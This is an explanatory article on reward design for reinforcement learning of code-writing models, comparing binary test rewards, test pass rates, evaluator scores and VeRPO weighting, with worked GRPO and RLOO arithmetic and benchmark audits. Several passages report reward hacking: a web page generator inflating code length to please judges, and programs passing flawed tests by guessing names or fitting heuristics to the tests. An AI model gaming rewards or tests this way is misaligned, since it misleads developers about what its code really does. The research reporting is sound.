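# Holistic Evaluator Scores versus Pass/Fail Signals as the Reward for Training Code Generators

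## How a reward trains a code generator

Language models that write code usually go through reinforcement learning late in their training. The model being trained, called the generator, attempts a programming task many times. Each attempt receives a numerical score, called the reward, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Most developers compute the reward by running tests on the program, but some now use a grade from an evaluator, a second model or agent that inspects the program. The Qwen Team, which builds Alibaba's language models, recommends in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) using such a grade as the primary reward when the task is to write a whole code repository.

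*CodeRL* (2022), one of the first systems of this kind, sorted each program into one of four outcomes (compile error, runtime error, failed test, passed test) and trained a second network to predict the outcome. RLTF (reinforcement learning from unit test feedback) followed in 2023. *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023) pointed out that two different programs can both earn the full test reward, and that a learned critic might come to distinguish between them.

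The effect of the choice of reward is easiest to see on programs that fail. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that takes a grid of integers and returns a grid of the same size, in which each cell holds the product of all the other cells, modulo 12345. One program multiplies all the cells together and then divides by the cell in question. It has to carry the full product, which runs to many thousands of digits on a large grid, so it passes 84% of the tests and then runs out of time. Reducing the product modulo 12345 would keep it small, but ordinary division would then no longer work, so this method can't lead to a correct solution. Another program contains a logical error and passes fewer tests, but Li and colleagues consider it more helpful because programs like it need only a small repair to be correct.

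A binary reward is 1 if a program passes every test and 0 otherwise, so both programs get 0. The test pass rate is the share of executed tests that a program passes. It is 0.84 for the dead-end program and lower for the repairable one. An evaluator that read the code could score the repairable program higher, provided it detected the error in the division.

### One training step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the algorithm that most of this work now uses or modifies, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). A step begins with a batch of tasks. For each task the generator produces a group of rollouts, a rollout being one complete attempt. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 per question, on mathematics problems; Li and colleagues sample 16 programs for each of 64 coding problems, and repeat the step 768 times. Each rollout then gets its reward, and from the rewards in the group the algorithm computes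 an advantage for each rollout:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and $N$ is the size of the group. The last part of the step changes the generator's weights $\theta$. Stripped to its core, the change is

$$\text{change in } \theta = \eta \, (A_1 g_1 + A_2 g_2 + \dots + A_N g_N), \qquad g_i = \nabla_\theta \log p_i$$

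where $p_i$ is the probability that the generator writes program $i$ when given the task, and $\eta$ is a small step size. The gradient $g_i$ is the direction in which the weights must move to make program $i$ more probable. A positive advantage moves them that way and a negative one moves them the opposite way. Every token of a program carries the same advantage, so a well-written function inside a low-scoring program becomes less likely along with the faulty code around it.

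GRPO as published discourages large changes to the generator in two ways. It removes the incentive to move a token's probability further than a set fraction from its value at sampling time, and it adds a penalty that grows as the generator drifts from a reference copy of itself. Li and colleagues ran their comparisons with neither mechanism active, so that differences between runs would come from the reward.

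The baseline could come from elsewhere. Proximal policy optimization, the older standard method, trains a critic to predict the expected reward, and that critic is typically about as large as the generator. GRPO saves the memory by using the group's own average. So does RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, took up for language models. It compares each rollout with the average of the others, and it does not divide by anything:

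$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Because rollout $i$ does not affect its own baseline, subtracting the baseline does not change the expected direction of the update. GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes updates steadier but can change their expected direction.

Suppose the generator has written four programs for the grid task and the reward is the test pass rate. One of the four pass rates, 0.84, comes from Li and colleagues, and the other three are invented for the arithmetic.

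| Program | Reward | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides the full product | 0.84 | +1.54 | +0.64 |
| Another unsuitable method | 0.40 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Sound method, logical error | 0.20 | −0.51 | −0.21 |
| Crashes on nearly any input | 0.00 | −1.16 | −0.48 |

The four scores have a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.311. For the first program, GRPO gives an advantage of (0.84 − 0.36) / 0.311 = 1.54, and RLOO gives 0.84 − (0.40 + 0.20 + 0.00) / 3 = 0.64. Under both methods, the update pushes the generator hardest towards the dead end and away from the program that needed one repair. With a binary reward, all four programs would score 0, so their advantages would also be 0 and the generator would learn nothing about this task from the step.

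*OR Else* (2026) notes that the advantage estimate depends on the convention for the standard deviation, so published advantages are not always comparable to the second decimal. The figures above divide the sum of squared deviations by four. Dividing by three, as statisticians do for a sample, would lower the first advantage to 1.34.

The two formulas always agree on the sign of the advantage, but they treat the spread of the rewards differently. An RLOO advantage is the distance from the group mean multiplied by $N/(N-1)$, here 4/3. If all four rewards in the table were ten times smaller, the RLOO advantages would also be ten times smaller, while the GRPO advantages would stay the same. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that groups in which nearly every rollout is right, or nearly every one is wrong, have a small standard deviation and therefore large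 GRPO advantages. With a binary reward and 16 rollouts, a lone passing program gets a GRPO advantage of 3.87, compared with 1.00 for each passing program when half the group passes. The corresponding RLOO advantages are 1.00 and 0.53. This effect is less desirable with a graded score, because GRPO magnifies small differences between scores whether or not they mean anything.

### Test outcomes and evaluator verdicts

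Binary rewards remain common. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), an agent keeps building on its own earlier code. Most steps earn a 1 only if the new code passes every check, and most of those checks include behavior from earlier steps. *ExecuCritic* (2026) also trains on a 0-or-1 test result under GRPO, and adds a critic that writes a critique and returns a score between 0 and 1. For bug repair, the Qwen Team also uses a script with a binary result. The team accepts a script only if it fails on the faulty repository and passes once the known fix is in place.

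For whole repositories the team turns to an evaluator agent. The agent receives the specification and the finished repository, breaks the specification down into a checklist of $N$ functional requirements, and decides for each item whether the repository meets it. It reports two numbers. The checklist pass rate is the share of items it marked as passed:

$$S_{\text{pass}} = \frac{\text{number of items marked as passed}}{N}$$

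The holistic score, $S_{\text{eval}}$, is a single graded judgement of the whole program and is not calculated from the checklist items. The team wanted this score because requirements differ in importance. Suppose a reading of the code shows that a repository satisfies 19 of 20 checklist items but fails the one requiring that the package can be imported. Its checklist pass rate is 0.95, even though no user can run the program. An evaluator can give the same program a very low holistic score.

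"Pass/fail" can refer to the outcome of an executed test or to an evaluator's yes-or-no verdict on an item of its own checklist. A test outcome comes from running the program and comparing its behavior with an expected result. A checklist verdict is a model's opinion, even when the model has run some code to form it, so a checklist pass rate of 0.9 does not mean that the program passed 90% of any test suite. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, makes a similar distinction between rewards from compilers and tests, which are deterministic and do not depend on a model, and learned evaluators, which can drift as the models behind them change.

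Qwen's *The Verification Horizon* argues for holistic scores as the primary reward signal. It compares them with the pass rate from the evaluator's own checklist verdicts, and judges both against each repository's score on an executed test suite. A win for the holistic score would show that it follows test results more closely than the checklist pass rate does. It could not show that the holistic score is a better reward than the tests, because the comparison uses test results as its standard.

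### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

A reward can also act as a filter. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, developers sample many outputs, keep those that a test or an evaluator accepts, and train the model to imitate them. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, did this with school mathematics problems. They sampled 100 solutions per question, threw out those with wrong answers or wrong calculations, and removed near-duplicates. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, about 53 of the 100 solutions were correct, and about 5 of those were distinct. Training on them raised its accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%. A 33-billion-parameter model produced more correct solutions, but they were less varied, and training on them did not improve its accuracy.

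With a cutoff of 0.5, this method would keep the dead end as an example to imitate and discard the other three grid programs. The discarded programs would have no effect on training, whereas reinforcement learning would make the generator less likely to write programs like them. Accepted programs all count equally, so a score of 0.95 has no more effect than a score of 0.55. *DeepSeekMath* credits this difference in weighting for GRPO's advantage over a version of rejection sampling that draws fresh outputs from the current model. However, the GRPO runs took their reward from a trained model and the rejection-sampling runs took theirs from a check of the final answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weighting.

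An evaluator used as a filter must let few bad programs through, but it can reject some good ones when there are plenty of candidates. Reinforcement learning uses every score, so the evaluator has to rank the programs in each group correctly and space their scores apart. *The Verification Horizon* warns that an evaluator which gives uniformly low scores leaves almost no variance in the reward and stalls learning. This is true for RLOO, but under GRPO only exact ties produce no update. Scores that are merely close together produce a full-sized update, which includes any noise in the scores. The Qwen Team tested its own whole-repository evaluator as a filter by fine-tuning a model on programs that scored 8 or higher, a level its evaluation prompt treats as an overall pass.

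### Every reward is a proxy

Users only partly know what they want from a program, and they often discover a requirement when they see a program that violates it. Tests, checklists and scores capture only part of this intent in a computable form. A reward's faithfulness is how closely it tracks the intent. The Qwen Team regards unit tests as taking little compute and being fairly hard to exploit, but covering only a small part of the intent. It regards model judges as more faithful, but open to exploitation by a generator that keeps improving. This ranking is plausible, but the team offers it as a framework rather than a measured result.

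A test-based reward is wrong when an incorrect program passes (a false positive), typically because no test covers the fault, or when a correct program fails (a false negative). The Qwen Team found tests with a typo in the expected output, so a program with the correct spelling would fail. These errors also affect reported results, because trained generators are usually measured by pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independently sampled programs passes all the tests.

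Training on a false positive makes the generator more likely to produce the faulty program, and training on a false negative makes it less likely to produce the correct one. An error on one program also changes the advantages of the others, because all the rollouts in a group share a baseline. If one program out of four is correct and only that one passes, its GRPO advantage is 1.73. If a faulty program also passes, both get an advantage of 1.00.

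A graded score has false positives only after someone has chosen a cutoff, as in rejection sampling. Reinforcement learning has no cutoff and instead compares each score with the others in its group. A broken program that scores 0.6 still gets a negative advantage if the group averages 0.7, but a positive one if the group averages 0.5.

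## What a pass/fail test reward tells the generator and what it leaves out

Under a binary reward, a group of rollouts changes the generator only if at least one program passes every test and at least one does not. How often that happens depends on how hard the task is for the current generator. Suppose each rollout passes with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the group contains $N$ rollouts. All of them fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, and all of them pass with probability $p^N$. In both cases every advantage is 0. The share of groups that carry any signal is what remains:

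$$P(\text{signal}) = 1-(1-p)^N-p^N$$

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Knapsack RL*, use this formula to explain why so much sampling goes to waste. Its values for three group sizes are:

| Chance that a rollout passes | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 0.1 | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
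| 0.9 | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |

The grid-task study by Li and colleagues used batches with a group of 16 programs for each of 64 tasks. In a batch of that size, nine or ten groups would provide a training signal if each program had a 0.01 probability of passing. At 0.001, only one group would, and roughly 1,000 of the 1,024 programs would have no effect on the generator.

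The formula is symmetric, so a generator that passes 99% of the time gets an update as rarely as one that passes 1% of the time. *Knapsack RL* reports both extremes during the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem. Early on, every rollout failed in nearly 95% of groups. The share of rollouts that contributed to an update never stayed above 60%, and it fell to about 20% by iteration 1,000, because the model by then solved many problems on every attempt and still failed others on every attempt.

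Another way to put the cost is to ask how many rollouts a task needs before its group is mixed. After the first rollout, the generator has to keep sampling until it gets the opposite result. If the first one passed, that takes $1/(1-p)$ further attempts on average, and if it failed, $1/p$. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) combines the two cases into

$$E[\text{rollouts}] = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

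which gives 3 rollouts at $p = 0.5$, about 100 at $p = 0.01$ and about 1,000 at $p = 0.001$. These are averages. To have a 90% chance of a mixed group at $p = 0.01$, a developer would need about 229.

Groups with both passes and failures also differ in how much they can contribute to training. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) shows that under GRPO with a binary reward, the absolute advantages in a group add up to an amount proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards, and that this sum limits the size of the update. With 16 rollouts, the sum is 16 when half of them pass but 7.75 when only one does. The group with one success therefore has about half the total weight, even though that success gets a large advantage.

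### Differences between programs that pass

A pass/fail outcome carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt was. An agent repairing a bug may read dozens of files and abandon a wrong theory before it finds the fault. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that the test outcome compresses all of this into a single success or failure.

A pass/fail reward also leaves out differences between programs that pass. Suppose two programs out of four pass, one running in time proportional to the length of the input and the other in time proportional to its square. Both get the same positive advantage, so the generator becomes more likely to write either. *Themis*, a paper by Ye, Liu and colleagues for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), calls valid but inefficient solutions that pass the tests "slow positives".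 If all four programs had passed, the reward would not have separated the efficient one from the inefficient one either.

Better tests could solve part of this problem. A large input with a time limit would fail the slow program, just as one failed the dead-end program in the grid task. But somebody has to think of that test, and some qualities, such as whether another programmer can follow the code, are hard to write as a test.

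### Remedies that keep the reward binary

The simplest remedy is to discard every group in which all rollouts passed or all failed, since these carry no signal, and draw more tasks until the batch contains only mixed groups. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses this method, called dynamic sampling. Its developers added their techniques one at a time to the training of a 32-billion-parameter model and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Dynamic sampling, added last, raised the score from 42 to 50, the largest gain of any technique.

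Discarded rollouts still use compute. At $p = 0.01$ and $N = 16$, a developer samples an average of 6.7 groups, or about 108 rollouts, to get one with both passes and failures. *DAPO* reports that total training time hardly changed, because the slowest outputs dominate the time a batch takes and the model needed fewer updates. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* points out that papers using dynamic sampling usually count only the updates, while the number of sampling rounds can be five times higher. It is doubtful that the time argument carries over from mathematics to repositories, where each extra rollout is a long session in its own container followed by a run of the tests. Masud and colleagues class the repair of repository issues as a task that is resource-intensive to check.

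Two other papers did not reproduce the gain from filtering. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that, with groups of eight responses, filtering used more compute and did not improve accuracy. It explains that the filter can remove the correct responses to a task and leave the inferior ones to be compared with each other, but this can't happen in *DAPO* as published, which removes whole groups. In *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 70.6 with filtering and 71.2 without it, a difference small enough that it could be noise. The two results suggest that *DAPO*'s eight-point gain on AIME depended on the rest of its recipe or on the model.

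Developers can also choose the tasks before sampling. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) lists several ways: keeping tasks within a band of accuracy, favoring tasks with high $p(1-p)$, training a model to find tasks with $p$ near 0.5, or skipping tasks that recently produced no signal. Using measured accuracy to keep tasks within a band has the same drawback as dynamic sampling, because the developer has to run rollouts on a task to learn that it is unsuitable. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids this by training an estimator that predicts each task's difficulty before any rollout. The estimator can be wrong, and difficulty changes as the generator improves.

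All of these methods steer training away from the hardest tasks. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that *DAPO*, with its fixed group size, nearly always discards tasks with a low pass probability, so training concentrates on tasks of medium difficulty. *Knapsack RL* instead keeps the hard tasks and redistributes the rollouts. It estimates each task's pass probability from the previous pass through the data, takes rollouts from tasks that need few, and gives some hard tasks as many as 93. On mathematics benchmarks, this raised average scores by 2 to 4 points with the same total number of rollouts. Matching those scores with equal group sizes would have taken about twice the computation.

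At $p = 0.001$, even 93 rollouts have only a 9% chance of producing a mixed group. Some tasks also stay unsolved because their instructions are unclear or their tests check something other than what the instructions ask for, and more sampling can't fix that. *The Verification Horizon* found that such low-quality tasks made up a much larger fraction of the tasks its model never solved than of those it solved often.

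### Errors in the tests

OpenAI's two audits of coding benchmarks provide the best available measurements of how often this happens. Both benchmarks are modeled on SWE-bench, which takes resolved issues from open-source Python repositories together with the code change that fixed each one. A program has to pass the tests that failed before the fix and regression tests that passed both before and after it. The generator sees the issue but not the tests.

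SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems that OpenAI selected in 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each candidate. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers re-examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. The tests required implementation details missing from the problem description in 35.5% of the 138, and checked additional functionality in 18.8%. Since OpenAI picked these problems for their difficulty, the 59.4% does not apply to the benchmark as a whole. The faulty problems number about 82, or 16% of the 500, and the audit did not cover the other 362.

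One faulty problem comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for type hints in generated diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails with an import error. Another faulty problem comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. The original change fixed three separate problems with one function, and its tests cover all three, but the task description includes only one.

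OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, confirmed that 200 were broken (27.4% of all public tasks), and a separate panel of engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). Both reviews looked only at flagged tasks, so they would miss any broken task that the filter missed.

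This audit also found tests that were too lenient and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The best models passed 80.3% of the benchmark's tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through lenient tests, lucky guesses or knowledge of the original fix. OpenAI saw such knowledge on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.2 recalled from a project's release notes a parameter that the tests required but the task description did not mention.

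These audits cover benchmarks, and no comparable audit of a training set is at hand. But developers build training tasks in much the same way. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tasks mined from repository changes and validated by running the tests before and after the known fix, as with the Qwen Team's bug-repair tasks. *SWE-Master* (2026) follows SWE-bench's protocol and gives a reward of 1 only if a patch passes all the tests of both kinds. The before-and-after check cannot detect an overly strict test. The pylint test fails on the old code and passes on the reference fix because that fix introduced the name `get_annotation`. Beam's developers also discard tasks with defects they can't repair, so their tasks may have a lower fault rate than the benchmarks. Training sets that nobody has reviewed by hand could well have a higher one.

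The effect of such a fault on training depends on how many rollouts get past it. If none of them guesses the function name, the whole group scores 0 and the only harm is wasted computation. If one out of 16 guesses it, the update strongly favors that program and makes any correct solutions among the other 15 slightly less likely, so the generator learns to guess names. Infrastructure failures would have a similar effect, which is why *SWE-Master* excludes tasks from the update when their container doesn't start.

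### Training with weak test suites

Lenient tests produce the opposite problem, groups in which everything passes. Ye and colleagues found that 39.7% of the problems in TACO, a large collection of programming-competition problems, had five tests or fewer. They had language models of different sizes deliberately write wrong solutions, to imitate programmers of different skill. The original tests caught 89.3% of these programs. In their own system, a model writes code that generates valid test inputs, and a known correct solution supplies the expected outputs. Its tests caught up to 95.6%.

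To see how weak tests affect training, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO on tasks from KodCode, a synthetic dataset. The scores below are averages over three coding benchmarks.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 57.2 |
| 10,000 random KodCode tasks | 56.7 |
| 10,000 KodCode tasks, without the easiest and least tested | 57.7 |
| Filtered KodCode tasks with new tests | 58.8 |

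On the random tasks, nearly every program soon earned the full reward, so the advantages shrank to almost nothing and the model ended up slightly worse than it started. Ye and colleagues attribute this to false positives. Easy tasks would produce the same curve, though, and the filter removed both easy tasks and poorly tested ones, so the rise from 56.7 to 57.7 could come from either change. The last row is more informative because it changes mainly the tests, and it is 1.1 points higher. On TACO, replacing the original tests improved four models by 0.8 to 1.8 points. (The paper's table gives one of the averages as 56.7, but the benchmark scores beside it average 53.9, so the range here uses 53.9.) These modest gains indicate that the quality of the tests limits how useful a binary reward is, and that better tests can improve training without changing the form of the reward.

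### The case for a binary reward

The strongest argument for the binary reward is that it measures exactly what the developer wants from testable code. Its expected value is $p$, the probability that a program passes every test, so raising the average reward is the same as raising pass@1. A generator can't improve its reward by passing more tests with an approach that can never pass them all. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, final results with a binary reward were about as good as those with the test pass rate, or better, even though the binary reward left many groups without an update.

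A pass/fail reward also takes little compute, because once the environment exists, scoring a program requires no further model calls. Unless a test is unreliable or a container is broken, the same program gets the same reward every time. Errors are usually easier to locate than in an evaluator's score, because a developer can rerun the test and read it. For example, OpenAI's reviewers traced the pylint fault to one import line, which the task's maintainer could repair.

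Test results also don't depend on how convincing the code looks. A program that returns the wrong value fails even if it has confident comments and an impressive structure. When the Qwen Team trained a web page generator on scores from judges that read the source code and looked at screenshots, the generator learned to write longer and longer code to raise its score. *DAPO* gives the risk of this kind of exploitation as its reason for using a fixed rule instead of a reward model. Generators do find ways to cheat tests, but only through code that executes.

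The lack of signal from a binary reward on hard tasks has some advantages. When all 16 programs fail, the generator stays unchanged. A reward that updates the generator from those failures must correctly identify which programs came closest. The signal also returns on its own as the generator improves, provided that the task is solvable and the training set contains enough easier tasks to bring the generator to that level.

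Masud and colleagues therefore recommend executed tests as the primary reward for code generation and repair wherever tests are available. This is difficult when the generator must write a whole repository from a specification. *The Verification Horizon* argues that no test suite prepared in advance can cover what such a specification leaves open. A generator that must also get every part of a large program right to receive any reward will spend much of its training under the conditions shown in the top rows of the first table.

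## Partial credit for the share of tests passed

When every program in a group fails, a developer can still get a training signal by rewarding each program for the share of tests it passes. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which trains a model on mathematics and code, uses this reward for its coding tasks. It argues that many programs are largely correct and fail only on corner cases, and that a binary reward discards the useful signal in them. Because the test pass rate needs no evaluator and no new tests, comparing it with a binary reward shows whether a denser signal helps even without an evaluator's judgement.

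### A controlled comparison

Li and colleagues made this comparison with three generators. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B reason at length before they answer, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct does not. The runs in each pair differed only in the reward. The researchers trained the generators on 3,521 Python problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset, two collections of competition-style tasks, and tested them on 403 held-out problems. Each run lasted 768 steps, or about 14 passes through the training set.

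| Generator and algorithm | pass@1, binary | pass@1, test pass rate | pass@16, binary | pass@16, test pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

At pass@1, the two rewards are within 0.3 points of each other in three of the pairs, and the binary reward is 2.2 points ahead on Qwen3-4B. At pass@16, the binary reward leads in all four pairs, by 1.7 to 2.3 points, but two points on 403 problems is about eight problems. In the first pair, 15 test problems were solved only by the binary-trained generator and 8 only by the other. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five. The four pairs also share their test problems, so they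 count for less than four independent results. These runs give no reason to expect partial credit to help, and only weak evidence that it hurts.

Partial credit helped the generator solve few new tasks, even though it should help most on tasks that the generator can't yet solve. In the first pair, both versions of the generator solved 2,650 of the training tasks and both failed 774. The version trained on the test pass rate solved 45 tasks that the binary-trained version failed, and the binary-trained version solved 52 that the other failed.

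Early in training under GRPO, the DeepSeek generator improved faster with the test pass rate as its reward than with the binary reward, but the binary-trained version later caught up. The early gap was much smaller under RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages of partly successful programs when few programs pass every test, whereas RLOO has no such step.

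*Magistral* (2025), Mistral AI's report on two reasoning models, describes a similar trade-off. In a 250-step experiment with a 24-billion-parameter model, rewarding the share of tests passed cut discarded data to a third, but the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench. Mistral did not adopt the reward.

Li and colleagues also tried two fixes, both on the DeepSeek generator under GRPO. One gave harder tests more weight, following *MiMo* (2025). MiMo sorts a problem's tests into difficulty levels and awards points for each level, much as programming olympiads award points for subtasks. In its strict version, a program earns a level's points only by passing every test at that level and at all easier ones. In its soft version, each test is worth an equal part of its level's points. Li and colleagues estimated each test's difficulty from how often solutions by three models passed it. The generator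 trained with the reweighted reward reached 40.4% at pass@1 and 55.3% at pass@16, no better than with the plain test pass rate. They caution that their version may differ from MiMo's, because some of MiMo's details are not public.

The other repair used the test pass rate for the first 256 steps and the binary reward for the remaining 512. It reached 40.6% and 57.8%, almost exactly the same as the binary reward alone. By contrast, *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) lists a warm-up with dense rewards among the factors that helped models learn families of synthetic coding problems they had never solved, even in many attempts. The two findings are compatible because a binary reward provides no learning signal on problems that the generator never solves, but the generator could solve most of Li and colleagues' training tasks, so a warm-up added little.

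### Why the extra signal did not help

Partial credit gave the generator plenty of graded feedback, so a lack of it does not explain the result. If a problem's tests tend to pass or fail together, nearly every program scores close to 0 or 1, and the signal is not much denser than pass/fail. Li and colleagues checked for this in the groups whose rewards were not all identical. In those groups, 47.2% of the programs had a reward strictly between 0 and 1, and 77.5% of the groups contained at least three different values.

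They then examined the direction of the updates. From an early point in a GRPO run with the test pass rate, they took 392 tasks for which no program in the group passed every test. For each task they obtained a correct reference solution from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. They computed the update that the failed programs would produce, applied a very small step of it to the weights $\theta$ to get $\theta'$, and measured how the probability of the reference solution changed:

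$$\Delta = \log p_{\theta'}(\text{reference}) - \log p_{\theta}(\text{reference})$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the update moved the generator towards this correct program. The measured values clustered tightly around zero. To check that the probe could detect progress, Li and colleagues added a rewritten copy of the reference solution, with a reward of 1, to each group. $\Delta$ then became noticeably more positive with either kind of reward.

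To find out why the effect was so weak, they repeated the probe with one program at a time on 20 randomly chosen tasks. In many groups, some programs raised the probability of the reference solution and others lowered it, so their effects largely cancelled.

The grid task shows how this can happen. A correct program can avoid division by multiplying, for each cell, all the cells before and after it, reducing modulo 12345 as it goes. In a grid with the cells 3, 4115 and 2, this gives 4115 × 2 = 8,230 for the first cell. Dividing the full product, 24,690, by 3 also gives 8,230. But 24,690 is twice 12,345, so the reduced product is 0, and no division can recover 8,230 from that.

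The brute-force program passes 84% of the tests without using any part of this method, so the update in the earlier four-program example favored it over the program with the sound method.

Li and colleagues estimated how common such cases are by having DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program in the 392 groups with the reference solution. They counted a program as helpful if it was close to the reference and a small patch would plausibly fix it. They counted it as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, was too slow, or relied on heuristics that seemed fitted to the tests. Both kinds appeared in 318 groups. In 116 of these (36.5%), the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one. In 225 of the 392 groups (57.4%), a harmful program had a positive advantage while a helpful one had a negative advantage.

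A model assigned these labels, and the second count depends heavily on the judge and the prompt. The original prompt included each program's test pass rate, which could have influenced the labels. Without the pass rates, DeepSeek-R1 found conflicting advantages in 41.9% of the groups, and in 21.7% with a stricter definition of "harmful". GPT-5.4 found them in 21.5% to 26.6%, depending on the prompt. The share of groups in which a harmful program ranked first varied less, from 28.8% to 37.4% across all the variants. That estimate of about a third is therefore more reliable than the 57.4% for conflicting advantages, which is the highest of the widely varying results for that count.

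Using a single reference solution is another weakness. Many problems have several correct solutions, so a program that uses a different valid method but has one small bug could count as harmful because it differs from the reference. The probe has the same limitation because it measures movement towards one particular correct program.

A near-zero $\Delta$ also explains why partial credit brings no gain better than it explains a loss, since a binary reward makes no update on these groups. Partial credit could do more harm in groups where one program passes. Suppose four programs pass 100%, 90%, 20% and 10% of the tests. With a binary reward, the correct program gets a GRPO advantage of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. With the test pass rate as the reward, the advantages are 1.12, 0.87, −0.87 and −1.12, so the update favors the faulty 90% program almost as strongly as the correct one.

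### Weighting tests by difficulty and number

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Binary* that VeRPO, a form of partial credit, yields gains of up to 8.83 points over a binary reward. They start by observing that most tests are easy. They count a test as easy if more than 80% of the programs sampled from Qwen3-8B pass it. For 53% of the problems in TACO, over 90% of the tests were easy before training.

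If the reward is a weighted sum of test results, subtracting the group's average gives each program the advantage

$$A_i = \sum_j w_j\,(s_{ij} - \rho_j)$$

where $s_{ij}$ is 1 if program $i$ passes test $j$ and 0 if it fails, $\rho_j$ is the share of the group's programs that pass that test, and $w_j$ is the test's weight. A test that every program passes contributes nothing, because $s_{ij}$ and $\rho_j$ are both 1. The trouble comes from large numbers of tests that most programs pass. Failing a few dozen of them costs a program more than it can earn back by passing a handful of hard ones.

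VeRPO sets the weights to

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-2\rho_j}}{n_j}$$

where $n_j$ is a smoothed count of the tests with a similar $\rho$. The numerator favors hard tests, and the denominator stops a large block of similar tests from dominating the sum. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with 100 tests that 95% of programs pass and 10 tests that 20% pass. Program A passes 90 of the easy tests and none of the hard ones. Program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones.

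| Reward | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0 | 0 |
| Test pass rate | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Weights for difficulty only | 13.50 | 10.85 |
| Weights for difficulty and number | 0.135 | 0.410 |

Only the last reward ranks B higher. That B should rank higher is an assumption, since it fails half of the easy tests. The method also can't raise the reward of a program whose error shows up on every input, because no set of weights gives credit for a failed test. If the logical error in the grid program with the sound approach broke most of its answers, VeRPO would still rank the brute-force program above it.

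VeRPO then adds a binary term for passing the whole suite, multiplied by 0.95 for each attempt used. Wang and colleagues trained on about 7,400 TACO problems with ten rollouts each. In their main setting, the generator gets up to four attempts at a problem and sees the execution results between attempts. The table gives pass@1 in that setting on LiveCodeBench and on problems from the competition site Codeforces.

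| Reward | Codeforces | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, standard GRPO | 31.61 | 30.50 |
| Test pass rate alone | 29.41 | 29.64 |
| Weights for difficulty alone | 35.23 | 30.28 |
| Weights for difficulty and number alone | 37.62 | 31.14 |
| VeRPO's binary term alone | 34.68 | 30.64 |
| Full VeRPO | 40.44 | 33.07 |

(The paper's text says that weighting by difficulty alone did worse than the binary reward on Codeforces, but its table shows the opposite.)

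The plain test pass rate scored below the binary reward on both benchmarks, which agrees with Li and colleagues and with *Magistral*. Full VeRPO scored 8.83 points higher than standard GRPO on Codeforces. With its binary term and no partial credit, VeRPO scored 34.68, so 5.76 of those points come from partial credit and 3.07 from other changes, such as the discount for extra attempts. Most of the 5.76 points depend on the correction for number, since adding the plain test pass rate or the difficulty weights to the binary term gave a Codeforces score between 35 and 36.

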